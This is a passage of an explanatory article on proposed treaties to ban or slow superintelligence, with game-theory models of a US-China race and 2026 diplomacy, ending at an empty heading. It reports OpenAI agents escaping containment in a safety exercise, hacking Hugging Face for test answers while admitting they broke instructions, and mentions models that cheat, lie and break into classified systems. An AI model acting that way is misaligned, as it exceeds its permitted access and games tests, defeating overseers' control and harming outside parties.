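# International agreements to ban or slow the development of superintelligence, and what a coalition of willing states can do

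## What a treaty on superintelligence would be, and who has called for one

A treaty on superintelligence would be a binding agreement between states to ban or slow the development of artificial intelligence far more capable than people. No such treaty exists. Researchers and campaigners have written several full drafts since 2023, and a growing number of scientists, legislators and former officials want governments to negotiate one.

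Their demands vary in strength. A ban forbids development until certain conditions hold, a pause stops it for a period, and a slowdown limits its pace. Most treaty campaigners want a ban, but the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors want a slowdown. Under their July 2026 plan, as reported in Axios' *First look* (2026), superintelligence would arrive over "maybe a decade or so" instead of within a single year.

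### Superintelligence, AGI and today's AI

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. This definition comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a model treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. Scher and colleagues expect AGI to come first. They want to halt development before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, because such a system might produce a far stronger successor within months or a few years.

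People now disagree about whether today's AI has reached AGI. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). AI is also already speeding up its own development. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Del Schlangen in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026).

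A law or treaty needs a test that a court or an inspector could apply, and the existing texts do not agree on one. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, which includes AGI, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The campaign group ControlAI also focuses on power, and its *Superintelligent AI* describes AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". An earlier MIRI text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, defines ASI as any AI capable of planning and executing the destruction of humanity.

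Definitions of superintelligence based on power or harm describe what people fear, but nobody can safely test in advance whether a system would meet them. The MIRI draft therefore presumes that any unauthorised AI development that breaks the treaty's limits on computing power and research is an attempt to build ASI. In practice, those limits would determine what the treaty prohibits.

### Treaties, declarations, pledges and laws

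A treaty legally binds only the states that consent to it, called its parties. A declaration records a political intention and creates no legal duty. For example, 22 countries adopted a declaration on keeping AI under human control during the UN General Assembly in September 2026. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed it as a start. A voluntary commitment comes from a company, which can revise it. In 2023, for instance, Anthropic said it would pause the scaling of its models if the technology outpaced its safeguards (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

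A national law can impose severe penalties, but only within one country's reach. The Sanders-Casar bill would punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison and companies with what its sponsors call the corporate death penalty. It could do little about a laboratory abroad, so it also directs the United States to seek international agreements.

A government first signs a treaty to endorse its text and signal that it means to join. It then ratifies the treaty, usually after its legislature agrees, and so accepts the treaty's duties as binding. In the United States, ratification requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. The treaty still binds nobody until it enters into force, typically once a set number of states, or certain named states, have ratified it.

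*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets the number of ratifications required at two. The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second state deposited its ratification with the UN Secretary-General, and each later state would be bound 30 days after its own deposit. Two small countries without an AI industry could therefore bring the treaty into force without constraining anyone who builds advanced models. Requiring many ratifications, however, would let a few reluctant states delay the treaty for everyone.

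Delay is a danger because a treaty can take three or four years to enter into force, and AI models change a great deal in that time. States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it entered into force in 1997. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty in 1991, and it entered into force in 1994. Dividing the work among several treaties can save time. The notes to the If Anyone Builds It draft expect several treaties for AI, and point out that separate agreements founded the nuclear inspectorate, limited the spread of nuclear weapons and cut the superpowers' arsenals.

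### What goes into a frontier model

To build a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, developers start with a mathematical function that contains hundreds of billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. They don't write the model's behaviour line by line. Instead, an automated process called training changes the weights little by little until the outputs improve by some measure. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from huge amounts of text and other data. Post-training shapes it for particular uses, for example by rewarding code that runs correctly. The resulting model works, but its weights are almost unreadable. Scher and colleagues stress that no one can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training.

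The computing used to train an AI model is measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. NVIDIA's H100, a standard AI chip, performs at most 990 trillion of these operations a second. At half that speed, one H100 would need about 250 years to train the model, and 2,000 would need about seven weeks. Algorithms also improve, so the same amount of computing produces a more capable model from year to year. Human researchers develop these algorithms, increasingly with the help of AI models. A ban that limited only computing power would still let AI advance through better algorithms, so the MIRI agreement restricts research as well.

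Chips are the easier of the two to control, because few firms can make them. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) describes three chokepoints in the supply chain. NVIDIA, in the United States, designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that builds the lithography machines that print their finest circuits. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, is a fourth chokepoint, because SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it.

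Miotti campaigns for a ban, and this account of the chip supply chain has exceptions. Google designs its own AI chips, and so does Huawei in China, where the manufacturer SMIC can fabricate them, though with less advanced equipment. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could together cut off the supply of the best chips, but not of every chip that could be used to train a dangerous model.

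### Why ban it

The main reason is that nobody yet knows how to ensure that a superintelligent system does what people intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. Scher and colleagues argue that developers cannot give a model a chosen goal because they cannot read its weights, while models are getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks. Developers have also failed at easier versions of the problem. Users still trick models into producing forbidden material, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users, despite developers' efforts to prevent this. People can correct these failures today, but they might not get a second chance with a system that can outthink them. Such a system could destroy humanity deliberately to stop people from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

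An incident in July 2026 strengthened this argument. More than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI models that act on their own over many steps) escaped containment during a safety exercise. Axios reported that they hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to Senator Bernie Sanders's office. The incident is strong evidence that current training does not reliably produce obedience, but weaker evidence about extinction, since the agents were only trying to find answers to a test.

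Estimates of the danger differ widely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. No one can measure such a probability, but the case for a ban does not depend on the higher estimates. Scher and colleagues consider even 10% unacceptable, because societies routinely impose strict controls on far smaller risks, such as those of nuclear power.

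In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the defence think tank RUSI, former British defence secretary Des Browne compares the development of superintelligence to the first nuclear test in 1945. Before that test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. No comparable calculation exists for superintelligence, and the scientists closest to it are raising the alarm.

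The other reasons would remain even if researchers solved alignment. AI that undermined nuclear deterrence could tempt a state to strike first. Criminals and terrorists could use AI for cyberattacks or new biological weapons. Cyberattacks are a near-term risk. Miotti quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as confirming that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A government could use AI for surveillance and propaganda and make its power permanent. Rapid automation could destroy jobs faster than economies adjust.

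Scher and colleagues hope these dangers will persuade people who do not fear misalignment, but the same dangers may also give governments a reason to build superintelligence. A government might badly want to be the first to own a system that it could control and expected to bring victory in war. Browne's claim that no state has an interest in anyone's having superintelligence is reasonable if the system would be uncontrollable, because it would then threaten whoever built it. Much of a treaty's appeal therefore depends on whether leaders believe the alignment argument.

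### The case against

Some critics think the danger is overstated. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes the inevitability of godlike AI as a story told by technology "prophets", in which only they can keep humanity safe from their own creations. Others regard talk of doom as advertising that distracts from the harm AI does now. Such criticism is a fair reason to discount what executives say, but it applies less to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the field who support a prohibition and have no commercial model to promote.

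Others accept that there are risks but prefer ordinary regulation. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, the British government told the House of Lords that existing expert regulators should oversee AI with help from the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models. In September 2026 the government declined to support a ban but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), a column in the conservative American outlet Townhall, also recommends regulation and better security.

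Schlangen objects in Reason to where the Sanders-Casar bill draws the line. The bill would outlaw any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Yet the sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the bill would make existing products illegal, and its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Better drafting could fix part of this, but a ban meant to stop development before AI can improve itself must now set its limit close to the capabilities of systems already in use, or below them.

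According to the Marketing AI Institute, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that if a ban lasts until superintelligence is proven safe, someone has to build it to supply the proof. Ball expects governments to set up an official institution to do this, which would give the most powerful technology ever made to bodies that already control armies and police. Miotti's 2023 draft gives grounds for this worry, because its agency would research highly powerful AI itself and could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. The MIRI agreement instead emphasises a halt of perhaps decades while alignment research catches up.

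### The calls for a treaty

Andrea Miotti wrote the 2023 draft while at Conjecture, an AI company. The draft drew on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Parties would forbid civilian and military work on AGI and superintelligence, along with any system above a cap on computing power. They would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. The draft created no inspectorate and only obliged the parties to negotiate one in good faith.

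In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published the next important call, a much shorter statement demanding a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reported more than 1,500 signatures, and the total later reached tens of thousands. Signatories included Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Mike Mullen, formerly the highest-ranking US military officer. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* also lists Prince Harry and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. People with such different views could sign partly because the statement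 did not specify who would impose the prohibition or how.

MIRI tried to fill that gap in November 2025 with a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, meant to show what the prohibition could look like in practice. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would head the agreement and alone form its initial council. MIRI's earlier draft had given power to a council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. They also concede that the political will does not yet exist.

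In 2026 legislators took up the campaign for a treaty. In May Senator Bernie Sanders asked Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping to make progress towards one at their coming talks, according to his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. The Canadian campaign followed in June. In its *Campaign Statement*, ControlAI asks Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. The statement's supporters include Liberal and Conservative members of parliament, several senators, and the Bloc Québécois members as a group.

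Miotti, by then head of ControlAI, published the first of two essays on 24 June, in the magazine Persuasion. It proposes that the United States prohibit superintelligence at home and then assemble a group of countries that would do the same. If anyone outside the group tried to build it, the group would respond with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence. Miotti admits that the US government has little interest in cooperation, but replies that people said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, and no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This comparison is too favourable to a superintelligence treaty. Four more states acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty or after leaving it, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have failed the first time anyone built one.

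The Sanders-Casar bill in the United States and a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel in Britain both appeared in September. ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that bills of its type very rarely become law. More than 70 British legislators, including 15 former ministers, then wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement and build "a coalition of the willing", a group of states that would act without waiting for everyone else.

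On 23 September, the day after Trump rejected any international scheme for AI at the United Nations, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act before "another warning shot". ControlAI had a part in the Canadian statement, the British bill and both essays, so the signatures show that the idea appeals across party lines, but not that many groups arrived at it independently. Not everyone who wants a prohibition puts a treaty first. On 24 September, Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's president, asked every country to use its own laws immediately to license AI developers, hold them liable for harm, halt work on self-improving AI, and shut companies that fail basic safety requirements out of its market.

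## Why the leading states race, and what could make them stop

The United States and China build almost all of the world's most capable AI models, so a treaty that left out either country would leave a leading developer free to continue. Officials in both countries talk about the dangers of AI, but both governments want their own companies to succeed, and each can cite the other as the reason. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when that is a good reason.

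### The race as a game

In this model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. Each state scores every outcome, and higher is better. The table lists State A's score first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state does best, with a payoff of 4, if neither races. A state that races alone gets 3, because it gains enormous power but may lose control of what it builds. If both race, each gets only 1, because they cut corners and may end up at war. A state that holds back while the other races gets 0, because it is left powerless against its rival or its rival's AI.

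A does best by making the same choice it expects B to make. If B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back too and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither state could do better by changing its own choice alone. Two states that would both rather hold back can still get stuck in a race because each fears that the other will race.

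In practice A has to guess whether B will hold back. Let p be the probability A assigns to that. Holding back is then worth 4p to A on average, since A gets 4 if B also holds back and 0 if B races. Racing is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 1 + 2p, so A should hold back if p is at least 1/2.

Verification, the means by which parties check on one another, can lower that threshold. Suppose inspectors would notice B's cheating early enough for A to restart its own programme and nearly catch up. A's score when B cheats might then rise from 0 to 0.75. Holding back is now worth 4p + 0.75(1 − p), or 0.75 + 3.25p, which equals the value of racing when p is 0.2, so A needs to see only a one-in-five chance that B will comply.

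Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, no matter how much A trusts B. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 4 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for both to race.

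In a prisoner's dilemma, a warning system that only reduces the cheated side's loss does not help, because each side still does better by racing. It gets 1 instead of 0.75 if the other side races, and 5 instead of 4 if the other side holds back. The checks must also reduce the gain from cheating. If inspectors catch a cheat half the time, and both sides then race, cheating is worth an average of 3 (halfway between 5 and 1) and being cheated is worth 0.5. This makes the game a trust dilemma again, and A should hold back if it thinks B's chance of complying is at least one in three.

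Cooperation in many real prisoner's dilemmas also becomes easier when the players meet repeatedly. A country that breaks a trade deal can expect its partner to retaliate next year, which keeps many countries from breaking their deals. The threat of retaliation gives less protection in a race to superintelligence, because a state that won decisively could prevent its rival from ever retaliating.

The two governments may also value the outcomes differently. Suppose A scores racing alone at 3 and B scores it at 5. B will race whatever A does. If A understands this, it will race too, because it scores 1 if both race and 0 if only B does. So one government that expects to win safely is enough to produce a race, even if the other would much rather hold back.

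### How beliefs about control change the game

The scores of 3 and 5 could describe the same prize as seen by two leaders who disagree about the risk. If winning with the system under control is worth 6, and losing control is worth 0, no better than defeat, then a leader who sees an even chance of keeping control would score racing alone at 3, and one who puts the chance at five in six would score it at 5. The game changes at a chance of two in three, where racing alone is worth as much as mutual restraint.

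With these numbers, even a fairly worried leader would still race. Dario Amodei's highest estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 25%. A leader who applied that figure to the loss of control would score racing alone at 4.5 and still prefer it to mutual restraint. That leader would hold back only if mutual restraint were worth more than 4.5, or if extinction counted as worse than defeat. Most people would say extinction is worse, since a defeated country still has living citizens, but a government that cares above all about its own survival may see little difference.

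### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual case for racing undermines itself. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a programme to acquire AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Katzke and Futerman accept the premises behind such proposals for the sake of argument, and try to show that anyone who believes them should conclude that the racing states face a trust dilemma.

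One premise of the race is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who favours an American lead, wrote that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". This could be true only if the system's abilities improved too quickly for rivals to match or stop it. The system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities is not completely dominated.

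The other premise is that states know all this and act rationally, mainly to ensure their own survival. A government that did not know about the advantage would have no reason to race for it.

A racing state would then have to get past three barriers, the first of which is war. If China thought an American project was about to make China's nuclear weapons useless, it would have a strong motive to attack data centres and chip factories before the project finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could avoid such an attack, and reject them all. If China did not realise what was at stake, there would be no race to win. The United States could not rely on hiding its progress, because a project of this size would need data centres that satellites could see. And if China expected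 to win the race itself, the race would be so close that neither country could spare time for safety.

Spying makes the problem worse. If Chinese agents can steal the weights of an American model, the United States loses its lead, but if they cannot, China has more reason to attack.

Next, the state would have to keep control of the system. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it, though they take no position on how likely a loss of control is. The sudden leap in ability that would give the state its military advantage would also leave researchers very little time to develop new methods of control.

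Finally, winning the race could destroy the winner's own political system. An American project meant to protect liberal democracy from China, for example, could end liberal democracy in the United States. The company, project leader or group of officials in charge of a superintelligence would have the same overwhelming power over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies, which would make a coup much easier.

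In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, a state scores 10 if both states hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (Their table matches their text only if the column player's score is read first.) By the calculation used earlier, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is above 1/9, or about 11%. They therefore believe that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough to sustain restraint.

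They also explain how a state might understand the danger and race anyway. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build the system, and it considers a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control. It will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. By the same reasoning, it would stop if an agreement provided inspections that convinced Washington the chance of a Chinese project was under 10%.

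The argument works well against people who believe that superintelligence would decide everything and that the United States must therefore get there first. It is less convincing as proof that states are in a trust dilemma, because it depends on how hard the barriers are to overcome. If a state has a 90% chance of getting past each of the three barriers, its chance of getting past them all is about 73%, and with a prize of 6, racing alone is worth about 4.4, more than mutual restraint. At 80% for each barrier, the overall chance falls to about 51% and racing alone is worth about 3.1. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and optimists and pessimists can both accept the list of barriers.

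Katzke and Futerman's case for verification has also weakened since 2024. They expected verification to work because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and would not yet be part of the economy. Today the most advanced models are commercial products that also help build their successors. An inspector would have to distinguish a forbidden project from a company's next release, which may use the same chips, staff and buildings. Katzke and Futerman foresaw part of this problem, warning that control would become harder if better algorithms reduced the size of the training runs needed.

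### How much safety a racer can afford

In Katzke and Futerman's model, states choose only whether to race. An older paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how carefully teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill level, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster and everyone gets nothing.

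The teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy for a rival to build safe AI as to build it itself, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When two teams have full enmity and know each other's skill, the weaker team gains nothing from precautions if it loses, so it would abandon them all if that could win it the race. The stronger team can therefore stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead in skill. If its lead is 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and there is an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the weaker team is less desperate to win and the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4, which reduces the chance of disaster to 60%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum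 of 1.

The model's most surprising result is that knowing more about the teams' skills makes the race more dangerous. Suppose two bitterly hostile teams each have a skill level drawn at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If everyone knows everyone's skill, the average lead is one-third, so the average safety level is also one-third and the risk rises to about 67%. The risk rises because teams that know they are close cut their precautions drastically, which outweighs the extra caution that a comfortable lead occasionally allows.

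More competitors also increase the danger. With five teams that know nothing about one another, the safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The danger is smaller if differences in skill are large compared with the speed a team can gain by taking risks.

This result doesn't count against verification, even though verification gives rivals information, because the two models involve different kinds of information. In the race game, it helps A to know whether B is keeping its promise. The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman includes no promises, and the harm comes from knowing how far B has got. Good inspections would therefore confirm that a state was not training forbidden models while revealing as little as possible about how capable its permitted ones were.

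In the model, no team can choose to stop, so one team always builds the AI. The model therefore cannot show whether states would agree to end the race, though it does show why a race between careful people can still be reckless and why reducing hostility helps.

### Leaders who do not share the fear

Both models assume that the players believe in the danger, but President Trump has given strong signs that he does not. In his speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026, he compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he also rejects (Kovac, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, 2026). He has also said that slowing down would help China catch up (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026).

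Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in talks with China, said in June that China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

Bessent's position is very close to the premise of *The Manhattan Trap*. If superintelligence is so powerful that nothing else would matter once China had it, then losing control of it would be at least as serious, and China has the same reason to fear an American victory. Katzke and Futerman's argument is a good reply to Bessent, but it does not change policy by itself, because it requires leaders who are informed as well as rational. A president who thinks the warnings are exaggerated will score racing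 alone at 5 or higher, and will race.

This objection therefore doesn't refute the models, but it changes which policies follow from them. Better inspections would do little to sway a government that sees no danger in winning the race. Its officials would first need evidence that their own side could lose control of its AI. The escape of OpenAI agents from a safety exercise in July might persuade them, because it happened in the leading country and China played no part in it.

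### Companies or states

It is also possible that the main players in this game are companies rather than states. Companies built the leading AI models without an American or Chinese Manhattan Project, and they compete with firms in their own country as well as with foreign ones. A treaty that satisfied the American and Chinese governments would not remove the rivalry between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

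Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model fits this situation better than the two-state game because its players can be any developers. It also helps to explain why executives who keep building might ask someone else to stop them. A company that slows down alone loses the race, but it loses much less if its rivals must slow down too. Several American AI leaders called for a coordinated slowdown shortly before the UN meeting, according to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight as Trump was rejecting it.

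A company can make such a request and still plan to win the race if the request fails. But the request shows that governments could solve the problem of competition between companies. The United States could impose the same limits on every laboratory in the country without consulting China. Trump says he refuses because China would catch up, so the rivalry between the two states also keeps the companies racing each other. An agreement with China would remove that reason.

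### What Washington says

Trump's speech at the UN is the clearest public statement of the American position. He said the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he would not stifle something that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution". Xinhua summarized him as saying that America would lead "safely and responsibly" and monitor the technology through the Department of Justice. The same day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the leading AI countries to share information about new dangers and called for an international framework to manage them.

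Trump also wants people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This can mislead anyone following the debate about a ban, because American officials who talk about super intelligence, or SI, usually mean AI of any kind, including today's chatbots.

The G20 ministerial statement of 2 September 2026 put national sovereignty at the centre of AI governance. A treaty is compatible with sovereignty in the narrow sense that each state chooses whether to join. But a ban on superintelligence would need foreign inspectors, or some substitute for them, at a country's most valuable data centres, and governments that stress sovereignty are likely to resist such inspections.

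Agreements with China are still possible. Trump objected to global control, but his administration has been willing to negotiate directly with Beijing. This makes a pact between the two countries, patterned on the MIRI agreement, more plausible in the near term than a UN treaty, although the administration has shown no interest in a pact that would limit American models.

### What Beijing says

China's public position is more favorable to international rules. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to remain under human control and for tests based on the level of risk. It also called for respect for national sovereignty and for every country's right to develop AI, and opposed exclusive groups and technological barriers. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November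 2026, he said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remained under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

These proposals combine safety with wider access to AI, and their objection to technological barriers is aimed at American restrictions on chips. They include no halt to building more capable models. A country that is behind also has an interest in rules that would restrain the leader. Xi's words are therefore weak evidence that China would accept a ban on itself.

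These statements are still useful, because a government that publicly insists on human control would find it awkward to reject an offer of mutual limits meant to preserve it. Washington could learn more about China's real preferences by making such an offer than by studying speeches, but it has not yet made one.

### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of safety talks at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who said such talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Officials could support talks for that reason whether they want to win the race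 or end it.

In September the contacts became more regular. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, and the United States proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Experts in Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management despite deep mistrust and American accusations of AI theft. China's commerce ministry called the exchange the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

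Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described Xi urging safeguards on AI and Trump resisting curbs. The two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but neither side described them as a negotiation about banning superintelligence. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) judged that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating.

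Before the leaders met again in November, Bessent said the countries would use the dialogue to share their methods of testing AI and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, while they continued to compete (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed there that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human. In the same interview, he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those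 that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described the disputes over chips and export controls as unresolved. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The military promise is broader than the nuclear one of 2024, but it does not change the scores in the race game. It concerns how armed forces use AI, not how powerful the models may become. It is also easy for both countries to make, because neither currently wants to let a machine start a war and they have announced no way of checking it.

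The incident channel could matter more. If an American or Chinese laboratory lost control of a model and the other country were told what had happened, both governments would have the same evidence about the danger of winning the race. That could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. The governments might not use the channel honestly, since reporting an accident also reveals to a rival what one's models can do. Exchanging test methods carries less risk than exchanging test results because, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model suggests, a rival learns how to check for danger without learning how close the race is.

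Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to start talking regularly before an AI crisis begins. This is a more modest aim than a ban, but a ban would also require regular talks.

### How far ahead the United States is

Trump's argument against slowing down depends partly on how soon China could take the lead, which by one measure could be soon. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to compare models that anyone can download with the best closed models available to the public. On 3 December the leading downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. The gap was larger in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI estimated in October that downloadable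 models as a whole were six to seven months behind.

The real gap between the countries may be wider, because the leading American companies have stronger models they have not released. China is also much weaker in hardware. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", though he has an interest in presenting American export controls as a success. A Chinese developer without enough good chips can come close to the best released models but may still struggle to overtake them.

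A lead of a few months supports Trump's claim that the United States could lose its lead by pausing alone for a long time. It also fits Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that a leader with a close and hostile rival can take few safety precautions without falling behind. But a short lead is a poor reason to refuse a mutual pause, because if both countries stopped together, the United States would keep whatever advantage it had then.

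China's progress may also depend partly on America's. If Chinese developers are copying American models, as Washington alleges, an American pause would slow them too by leaving them less to copy. Officials cannot consistently argue both that China advances mainly by imitation and that it would race ahead with nothing new to imitate.

A mutual pause would keep China in second place, perhaps for decades. Beijing might therefore ask for something in return, such as access to chips for permitted uses, which American export controls now limit. The United States would be more willing to agree to this if it trusted the inspections.

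### Whether the American position could shift

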